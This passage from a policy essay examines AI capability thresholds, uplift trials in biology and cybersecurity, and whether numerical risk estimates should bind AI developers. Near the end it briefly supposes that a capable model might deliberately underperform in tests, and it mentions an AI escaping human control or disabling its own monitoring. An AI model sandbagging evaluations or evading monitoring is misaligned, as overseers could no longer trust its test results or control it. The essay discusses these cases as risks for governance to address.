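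The low success rate without AI may be the trial's most useful finding for risk models. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12%, about twice the actual figure. METR says novices' starting ability had been a major point of disagreement, and researchers can now interpret future results more easily. For example, an increase of 15 percentage points would more than triple the success rate.

### Why the result may not apply to newer models

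Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running, and models have improved a great deal since. For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a team from RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio read the participants' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the models. The team found that some failures came from bad advice that newer models no longer give.

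The reanalysis concentrated on the DNA task. Participants first had to choose the right pieces of DNA to join, which they could do on a computer before any work by hand. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly, but many of them had ordered several pieces, including wrong ones. According to the notebooks, only 33 used the right pieces in their last attempt, 29 of those also used a method that could work, and 12 people in the group succeeded.

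The success rate for the hands-on work was therefore 12 out of 29 (41%), not 12 out of 56 (21%). Rodriguez and colleagues treat 41% as an upper estimate, because the people who chose wrongly might have failed at the hands-on work too. Even so, the models' mistakes clearly stopped many people before their manual skill mattered. Models from 2026 avoid several of those mistakes and handle badly written questions better, so a new trial could well find more uplift.

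Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, arguing that a lack of laboratory experience was never a strong defence because the simplest route to misuse requires only basic skills. The cell-growing results partly support them, since more than half of the group without AI succeeded without a teacher. But only one in 15 of that group completed all three tasks, even though the organisers supplied an equipped laboratory and the materials. A real attacker would have to find both and combine the separate steps into one working process.

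The trial may also have understated what its models could do for a more skilled user. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. But people who used AI more did not do better at growing cells, so practice alone might not have changed the result.

METR proposes running large trials about twice a year to work out what benchmark scores mean, and using benchmarks to assess models released in between. The Hong trial cost $1.9 million, less than one leading biology benchmark did. Time is a larger problem than cost, because a trial takes months and companies usually decide on a release within weeks. METR thinks a company could accept this delay if it can tighten a model's safeguards later. It could not tighten them after releasing the weights publicly.

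### Bigger effects on a screen

AI makes a much larger difference on biology tasks that require no laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. People with access to AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Most of the models came from the same generation as those in the Hong trial.

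The two studies used different tasks and measures, and the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against directly comparing uplift estimates from written tests with those from laboratories. Still, a company that judged danger from the computer tasks alone would probably have overestimated how much these models helped in the laboratory. Even with a model's help, novices got most answers wrong, and *Novice Uplift?*, a critical blog post, puts their accuracy at about 17%. The models often did better alone than the novices using them, so people may get more out of the same models as they learn to use them.

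Companies have also tested whether AI helps people plan an attack. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) report a trial for Amazon in which 527 non-experts planned hypothetical chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Experts scored the plans without knowing who had used AI. The researchers decided in advance to count uplift as material only if the improvement was statistically significant and at least 10% of the scoring scale. The improvement also had to appear both when people used AI from the start and when they used it to revise an existing plan.

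Only the radiological plans met this standard. Amazon added safeguards and repeated the test, and the model no longer exceeded the limits. In biology, the experts judged that 19% of the AI-assisted plans contained expert-quality instruction, yet the plans weren't materially better than those of people who had only a search engine, so good instruction did not guarantee a better plan. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so their chances of success are expert guesses.

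Setting the rule in advance avoids the problem Anthropic had with its upper threshold, whose wording it had to interpret after testing. But requiring statistical significance puts the burden of proof on showing an improvement, which is wrong for a safety decision. Small trials rarely produce significant results, so a company could stay below the threshold by recruiting fewer people. Under a precautionary version, the company would add safeguards unless the trial ruled out an improvement of 10% of the scale.

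Sample size is a concern because many trials are far smaller than Amazon's. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a planning trial with 20 participants that compared the company's new model, Beam, with a rival model, Kimi K3. Reflection acknowledges that individual submissions could substantially change the averages. Also, finding no difference between the two models would not show that either was safe.

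### Do cyber scores predict attacks?

So far, most of the evidence on whether cyber test scores track real harm is about finding software flaws, not about attacks, although attacks happen constantly and might be compared with the scores. Anterola and colleagues cite a system of AI agents that found 203 confirmed, previously unknown flaws in open-source software. This shows that AI can find real weaknesses as well as solve exercises, but not how many attacks will follow, because defenders can use the same ability to find and fix the flaws first.

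The simulated network attack also seems to test different skills from those experts expect AI to improve most. In Barrett and colleagues' model of ransomware attacks on small companies, AI helps most with breaking into a network and running malicious code. In the simulation, testers set the entry point, and models have the most trouble moving between computers and extracting data. A better score might therefore reflect progress on steps that don't currently limit criminals.

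Trials with people could help close this gap. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a randomised trial run for the UK's AI Security Institute from September 2025 to January 2026. Its 157 participants attempted challenges such as finding and exploiting software flaws, half of them with AI. The design resembles that of the Hong trial and measures what lower-skilled attackers can do with a model, rather than what the model can do alone. Analysts would still need to know how many such people would attack a real target, and how well its owners would defend it.

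### When a fixed threshold becomes too strict or too lax

Even if a company sets a threshold correctly, the same capability can lead to more or less harm a year later, because the rest of the risk model can change.

| Change since the company set the threshold | The threshold is now |
|---|---|
| More people try to cause harm | Too lax |
| More skilled groups start using the model | Too lax |
| The company limits access to vetted customers | Too strict |
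| Someone steals or publishes the weights | Too lax |
| Governments make dangerous materials harder to obtain | Too strict |
| Robots take over difficult laboratory work | Too lax |
| Defenders fix flaws or detect outbreaks sooner | Too strict |

Attackers' intentions are hard to observe, but companies sometimes see signs of them. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for biology research that worried Anthropic, which disclosed the cases in September 2026. Five cases are far too few to estimate how many people want to cause harm, and worrying research isn't proof of bad intent. But the cases show that risky requests can come from trained scientists, whereas the threshold that all the leading developers share concerns people with little expertise.

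The same model can help people by different amounts depending on their expertise. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* explains that experts may gain less in relative terms but pose a greater danger in absolute terms. In an invented example, AI raises a novice's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.4% and an expert team's from 20% to 25%. The novice's chance quadruples but rises by only 0.3 percentage points, while the expert team's chance grows by a quarter, or 5 points. A threshold based on doubling the chance of success would catch the novice's gain but miss the expert team's larger absolute increase.

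Physical obstacles currently make many biological thresholds stricter than the risk alone would require. The Frontier Model Forum therefore says companies should mainly use the shared threshold to decide when to investigate further or add safeguards, which is reasonable for a threshold that may be triggered early.

However, these obstacles may not last. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi et al., 2026) tested AI agents on three biology tasks that also require programming, and every agent beat the median expert on all of them. In three laboratory experiments, a robot following instructions written by OpenAI's o4-mini-high, a 2025 model, assembled DNA with the expected sequences. Assembling DNA is far short of making a weapon, but it used to require manual skill and can now be done by programming a robot. A company that had relaxed a threshold because novices lack laboratory skills would need to reconsider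 that decision.

Several of these changes can happen at once. If the number of attacks doubles while better defences cut the success rate by a third, harm still rises by a third. Someone who looked only at the defences would conclude that the threshold was now too strict. Companies have a commercial reason to notice when a threshold is too strict, since it delays or restricts their products, but not when it is too lax. A regulator would therefore do better to schedule reviews in advance than to wait for companies to ask for one.

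## Deciding how far numerical risk estimates should bind

When a regulator reviews a capability threshold, the latest risk estimate may conflict with it. Suppose a model is below every threshold its developer has set, but analysts estimate that it would add twice the tolerable risk. Someone must decide whether the estimate blocks the release or only counts as a reason against it. A limit means little if a company can ignore it. But the estimate may be badly wrong, and a company that wants to sell the model has an incentive to keep the estimate low.

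Experts disagree about how far numerical risk estimates should bind companies. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked 166 specialists in late 2024 how far they agreed with 98 statements, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The idea that risk thresholds should inform deployment decisions averaged 1.22. A strict rule, under which a company may not deploy a system that exceeds the threshold, averaged 0.00. At most 22% of respondents gave the neutral answer on the strict rule, so the zero average mostly reflects opposing views rather than indifference.

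They agreed more about the problems with setting thresholds. Most thought that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (1.54), that companies may play down risks to stay within them (1.44), and that reliable ways to estimate risk are lacking (1.23). They firmly opposed leaving thresholds to AI companies alone (−1.43) and, more mildly, to governments alone (−0.42). They preferred panels that also include academics, civil society and the people affected (1.08).

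Private-sector respondents were less keen to base capability thresholds on risk thresholds, giving the idea an average score of −0.08, compared with 0.70 for everyone else. The private-sector group was probably very small, because all the averages that Schuett and colleagues report for it are multiples of one-twelfth, which suggests only 12 respondents. The researchers also never asked whether thresholds are a good tool, and they acknowledge that their survey may have implied that thresholds are.

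### Estimates that inform a decision without settling it

Koessler and colleagues hold the view that scored 1.22. They argue that companies should use risk estimates to help set capability thresholds, and may also consult them directly before a release, but should not base either decision on an estimate alone until the methods are more reliable.

They see several advantages in a numerical limit. It refers to the harm society cares about, whereas a capability threshold may single out an ability that turns out to be harmless. It also allows comparisons between fields. Without a common unit, a company could spend heavily on preventing biological attacks while accepting ten times as much risk from cyberattacks without noticing. Setting the limit in advance makes it harder for the company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found was acceptable. And developers can meet a limit in any way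 that works, so a regulator does not have to prescribe safeguards that may soon be out of date.

The main argument against relying on a risk limit is that risk estimates are poor. Another is that AI, like electricity, has so many uses that its suppliers cannot answer for all the consequences. Koessler and colleagues reply that courts already deal with this problem, since causing a harm is not always enough to make someone liable for it. They think limits are easiest to justify for single events that cause large-scale harm, where no other developer built the product that did the damage. People will also disagree about how to value lives and future generations, but companies already make these value judgments implicitly whenever they release a model.

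A risk estimate above the limit could have consequences short of banning a release. The company might have to tell its board or a regulator, either of which could have the power to veto the release, or let outsiders run further tests. A company could also keep a capability threshold that is estimated to allow too much risk, either because the capability is very beneficial or because there are good reasons to doubt the estimate.

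The weak point of this approach is that it lets a company overrule an estimate it doubts. A company can nearly always find reasons to doubt an inconvenient estimate, so the motivated reasoning that the limit was meant to prevent could return. Defenders of the approach can answer that under a strict rule, the motivated reasoning would just move into the estimate itself, where outsiders would find it harder to see. A company that overrules an estimate at least has to admit that the estimate exists. This answer is convincing if someone outside the company learns of the decision and can stop it, but much less so if the company decides alone.

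### How a company could get a low number

Nobody has to falsify anything to produce a misleading estimate. Suppose that a model's true risk is above the limit, but that any one team of analysts has a 30% chance of mistakenly putting it below. A company that hires one team has a 30% chance of passing. If it hires five teams that work independently and publishes only the lowest estimate, its chance of passing is

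1 − 0.7^5 = 0.83, or 83%.

Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or require companies to use more assessors, including outsiders with a range of views. A company could also divide the work so that each assessor sees only one stage and cannot tell which answer would bring the total below the limit. For a biological attack, different people would estimate how much AI helps with each stage: coming up with the idea, then acquiring, growing, preparing and releasing the pathogen.

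Dividing the work does not help if all the assessors err in the same direction. If each of the five gives a probability that is 20% too low, the combined estimate is about a third (0.8^5) of what it should be. It therefore matters who chooses the assessors. Jackson and colleagues list random assignment of evaluators as an idea that deserves research, and their workshop participants objected to any organisation auditing a risk model it had helped build.

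### Limits that a regulator enforces

SaferAI's researchers would give numerical risk estimates more authority. One option that Touzet and colleagues describe is for developers to model a system's risks, independent experts to audit the work, and a regulator to compare the result with a preset limit before certifying the system for deployment.

SaferAI argues for this by first pointing out that every capability threshold already implies a tolerable level of risk. *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, a post about the organisation's approach, recounts a typical argument over whether a company's safeguards are strong enough. One person fears an attack that could kill more than a million people and thinks it quite likely. The other puts the probability at about 5% and finds that acceptable, because not developing AI seems at least as risky. They disagree about how likely the attack is and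 about how much risk is worth taking, and no test of the model can settle the second point. If the company publishes only a capability threshold, critics can't see either disagreement and have nothing specific to challenge.

The post also argues that poor estimates improve once people have to publish them. The first study to apply probabilities systematically to reactor accidents appeared in the United States in 1975. Four years later, the Three Mile Island accident involved a chain of equipment failures and human errors. Touzet and colleagues say that traditional methods had struggled to predict such chains and that probabilistic methods were well suited to them. Early nuclear estimates were often poor, but publishing them invited outside scrutiny, and engineers and regulators gradually improved them.

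AI risk models may not improve in the same way. Nuclear engineers could check many parts of their models against real pumps, valves and near-accidents, but AI risk modellers can check much less of theirs. Jackson and colleagues point out that nobody can show that a risk model is valid without comparing it with outcomes, yet its purpose is to prevent those outcomes. A risk model could therefore be good enough for choosing between safeguards and still be a bad basis for a licence.

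SaferAI could reply that trials with human participants and records of smaller incidents can test parts of a risk model, and that rejecting a doubtful estimate means relying on an unstated one. This reply is stronger for cyberattacks, which happen every day, than for biological attacks. A regulator might reasonably start licensing AI models based on their estimated cyber risk years before it does so for biological risk.

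Independent auditing has its own problems. Some participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop liked the idea of a body that would compare rival risk models, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for climate science. But they noted that the panel works by consensus, which exposes it to pressure from governments that prefer cautious conclusions. They added that its projections have tended to understate the pace of warming relative to the upper end of the models. An AI panel would face similar pressure from companies. Developers who fear being sued may also keep quiet about a danger they have found but not yet fixed, so participants suggested legal protection for those who report in good faith.

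### Whether the numbers deserve any authority

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not use forecasts of human extinction from AI at all. They think a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic only by citing similar past cases, a theory from which to calculate it, or personal judgement backed by a good record on similar questions. In their view, all three fail here because nothing similar has happened, no such theory exists, and nobody has such a record.

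Astronomers can estimate how often large asteroids hit by extrapolating from the thousands of small impacts they have seen, because size and frequency follow a regular physical relationship. No comparable relationship is known for AI risk, which depends on technical progress and on how people govern the technology.

Their best evidence is a months-long forecasting tournament in 2022 in which participants tried to change one another's minds. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The estimate of an AI expert at the 75th percentile was at least 100 times that of a superforecaster at the 25th.

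The spread alone would not make the forecasts useless. Divided evenly over the 78 years to 2100, 0.38% is about 1 in 20,000 a year, which is still roughly 5,000 times the limit that Stuart Russell proposed. If every estimate in a range is above a limit, people can agree that the risk is too high without agreeing on the exact number. But a range is useful only if there is some reason to think that the truth lies inside it, and Narayanan and Kapoor see no such reason.

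They also argue that nobody could detect a forecaster who consistently overestimates rare risks. Their example compares a forecaster who always knows the true probability with one who is just as good but never goes below 1%. Under a standard logarithmic scoring rule, they calculate that it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts before the better one was 95% likely to have the higher score. But the two forecasters predict different events, so luck in the events they get hides the difference in skill. If they predicted the same events, about 100,000 forecasts would be enough, and if all the events had probabilities below 1%, little more than a thousand would do. Researchers could collect a thousand such events in cybersecurity, though they could not do this for extinction.

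The same scoring rule gives forecasters a reason to err on the high side. The penalty is infinite for assigning zero probability to an event that then happens, but very small for overestimating the probability of a rare event. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that people who worry about AI are more likely to take up forecasting it. Companies have the opposite incentive, so the likely direction of the error depends on who makes the estimate.

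### Whether the criticism reaches narrower estimates

Narayanan and Kapoor write about extinction and public policy, and they accept that forecasts may help companies make private decisions. Their three tests are still a good way to examine each of the narrower estimates that go into a capability threshold.

A model of ransomware attacks has fairly good evidence behind it, since past attacks support the baseline and trials can test some of the steps. Its weak part is still the experts' judgement of what a benchmark score implies about a criminal's chances of success, which almost no past cases or theory support. For biological attacks, analysts also lack a record of how many people attempt them. The criticism therefore applies to only some of the quantities in a risk model.

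An estimate broken into parts can still be far off if one part is very uncertain, though. If analysts know four factors to within 20% but the fifth only to within a factor of 100, the product can be wrong by a factor of 100 or more.

The parts of a risk model do help with Narayanan and Kapoor's other complaint, about legitimacy. They argue that officials who restrict people's freedom must be able to explain why, especially when the burden is heavy and uneven, as it would be if a government restricted openly released models. "A forecaster said 3%" is a poor explanation, but a risk model lets a business that loses access see, for example, how many attackers the government assumed, and argue that there are fewer. An estimate that people can challenge in this way may still be wrong.

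A government that refuses to use a number still implicitly judges whether the risk is tolerable when it allows or blocks a release. Narayanan and Kapoor would prefer policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates. That works well for measures that impose little burden, such as incident reporting. It gives little help with a burdensome measure such as halting a model, which may be clearly right if the yearly risk is 1% and clearly wrong if it is one in a billion.

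### When the analysis itself is wrong

Very small estimates have a further problem, which Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg set out in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). An estimate is only as good as the analysis behind it, so the risk that matters has two parts:

risk = (chance the analysis is sound × estimated risk) + (chance it is flawed × risk if it is flawed).

Suppose that analysts estimate a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe. There is a 1% chance that they have made a serious mistake, and if they have, the real risk is 1 in 1,000. Then

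risk = (0.99 × 0.000000001) + (0.01 × 0.001) ≈ 0.00001,

or about 1 in 100,000. This is 10,000 times the original estimate, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. Lowering the estimate to one in a trillion would make no practical difference. Halving the chance of a mistake would halve the risk.

Mistakes can also make an estimate too high, but these do not cancel out the mistakes that make it too low. If the estimate is one in a billion, the true risk can be lower by at most one in a billion, but it can be as high as certainty.

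In this example, analysts could support a total of one in a billion only if their chance of a serious mistake was below one in a million. It is hard to believe that any analysis of AI is that reliable. Aviation engineers face the same problem, but certified aircraft have flown long enough to show that the calculations were not badly wrong.

The effect is much smaller for moderate limits. If an analysis estimates the risk at 1 in 200, but there is a 10% chance that it is wrong and the risk is actually 1 in 20, the total risk is about 1 in 105, not quite twice the estimate. A regulator could allow for that with an ordinary safety margin. Model uncertainty is therefore a much stronger reason to distrust claims that a catastrophe is extremely unlikely than to reject estimates of around 1%.

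The two extra numbers are also guesses. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that no model can estimate the probability that it is wrong, so anyone who takes this uncertainty seriously relies on judgement for the largest part of the answer.

A capability threshold has the same problem, even if the company never claims that the risk is one in a billion, because the threshold depends on someone's belief that models below it are safe enough. Suppose analysts think such models add a one-in-a-million risk each year, but there is a 5% chance that they have overlooked an easier route to the same harm, which would make the risk 1 in 100. The total risk is then about 1 in 2,000, 500 times what they believed. The company would publicly report only that its model is below the threshold, so outsiders would have no figure to correct.

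If the company sets the threshold well below the level of ability that worries it, the threshold offers some protection, because the margin covers some mistakes, including ones nobody has thought of. But the company cannot tell how large a mistake the margin would cover without the risk estimates it had hoped to avoid.

### Fixed requirements as insurance against bad numbers

Other industries guard against flawed calculations with some requirements that apply regardless of the calculated probability. The table gives examples from the five industries that Touzet and colleagues surveyed.

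| Industry | Fixed element | Use of probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | The reactor must withstand a sudden loss of coolant combined with the worst single failure of a safety system | Estimating how often accidents would damage the core and harm the public |
| Aviation | The aircraft must still climb safely if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off | Ranking hazards by probability and severity |
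| Finance | Banks must pass stress tests such as a severe recession | Estimating a loss that a portfolio should exceed on only, say, 5% of days |
| Cybersecurity | Severity scores for known flaws, which mostly ignore how likely an attack is | Simulating yearly losses in dollars |
| US Navy submarines | Builders must prove with verifiable evidence that the hull is watertight and the submarine can recover from flooding | Assessing new technology, such as lithium-ion batteries |

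The cybersecurity entry is the least convincing, since a severity score is not a requirement and guarantees nothing. The submarine programme, SUBSAFE, is the strictest. It does not accept probability estimates as grounds for certification because nobody can verify them. Inspectors will not certify a submarine without observations, measurements or test results, however good the work was.

The earlier arithmetic shows why a fixed requirement is valuable. Suppose a regulator also requires a second safeguard that would stop 99% of the harm even if the analysis were flawed. The risk if the analysis is flawed then falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000, and the total risk falls from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 10 million. Improving the one-in-a-billion estimate could not have achieved this. The gain depends on the second safeguard not sharing the mistake that undermined the analysis.

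Fixed requirements alone are not enough, because people choose them with particular accidents in mind. From the late 1990s, aviation regulators added a system of hazard analysis after finding that compliance with design rules did not prevent accidents in which people, procedures and technology interacted badly.

AI regulators could impose some fixed requirements now, such as that no single safeguard failure may give the public access to a model's most dangerous abilities. For example, testers would switch off the filter on users' requests and check whether monitoring or another safeguard still blocked dangerous requests. This requirement resembles the FAA's rule against single failures, and testers could check it without estimating the number of attackers. Koessler and colleagues similarly recommend that companies setting capability thresholds use established design principles such as redundancy,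 along with systems that fail safely.

A regulator could let risk estimates add requirements but never remove them. An estimate above the limit would trigger more safeguards or stop a release, while an estimate below it would not excuse a company from the fixed rules. The FAA's separate rule on hidden failures already works this way. Companies would still prefer a low estimate but would gain less from it. Developers of harmless models would also have to pay for the fixed safeguards, which is a reason to keep those safeguards few and apply them only to the most capable models.

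### The case for AI that developers can prove safe

Touzet and colleagues want a stronger guarantee than this. They argue that some harms are so severe that their probability must be zero, and that developers should have to prove these harms cannot happen.

Touzet and colleagues accept that today's AI cannot meet such a standard. A nuclear regulator can list the accidents that a reactor must survive, but nobody can write a complete list for a system that people use for almost anything. A model may find a way around a rule that seemed to have no loopholes. Some catastrophes, such as an AI system escaping human control, are impossible to test directly. They therefore call for urgent research into provably safe AI designs and into ways of understanding how existing models reach decisions.

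They expect developers to need such proofs at about the stage when risk models stop working. A very capable model might deliberately underperform in tests or get full marks on every benchmark, leaving analysts little to base an estimate on. On this view, better risk estimates are only a stopgap until the proofs are available.

A proof covers only the statement proved. An aircraft that can climb after losing an engine can still crash for other reasons, and no industry in the survey has reduced the risk of catastrophe to zero. For misuse, it is hard even to say what should be proved. The same explanation of how a virus spreads could help a vaccine researcher or an attacker, and the text doesn't show which of them will use it. A proof that a model cannot disable its own monitoring seems more realistic, because developers can define the monitoring system precisely.

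Even a partial proof could make a large difference if it ruled out a whole class of failures. By the logic of Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, less would then depend on a risk analysis that might be flawed. But a regulator would still need a way to judge harms that nobody can define precisely, including most of the biological and cyber risks that capability thresholds now cover.

### Holding AI to existing limits

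Many safety engineers object to AI companies negotiating new standards at all. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) argues that companies and AI safety organisations have taken over decisions about acceptable risk that belong to the democratic process. In Khlaaf and West's view, these groups use a supposed arms race and speculative fears of extinction to justify looser limits, and replace established safety methods and terms with poorly defined alternatives. They call this "safety revisionism" and are especially concerned about military uses of AI.

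Khlaaf and West would instead apply existing rules, which require safety-critical and defence systems to comply with assurance frameworks that match established risk thresholds. They see no reason to exempt the large general-purpose models behind today's AI products.

The complaint about terminology has some basis, since an aviation engineer would not recognise the "risk thresholds" in OpenAI's first safety policy as limits on risk. It is also reasonable to be suspicious when an industry finds the usual standard impossible to meet and proposes one it can meet.

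One objection is that nobody knows how to show that a large language model meets a limit such as one failure in a billion hours. Even aviation's process-based route for software depends on engineers tracing each requirement through to the code, and a trained model has no such code. Applying the existing rules could therefore amount to a ban. Khlaaf and West's principle suggests that a company should still not supply a model to help select military targets if it cannot show that the model is safe enough for that purpose, because an aircraft maker that cannot show that its design is safe does not get a lower standard either.

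That reply is persuasive when a model is part of a system with a defined purpose, because the system already has a risk limit and someone responsible for meeting it. It is harder to apply to a chatbot that a stranger might use to plan an attack. No existing framework limits how much a general-purpose product may add to the risk of terrorism, so a regulator who wanted to follow Khlaaf and West there would first have to set a limit.
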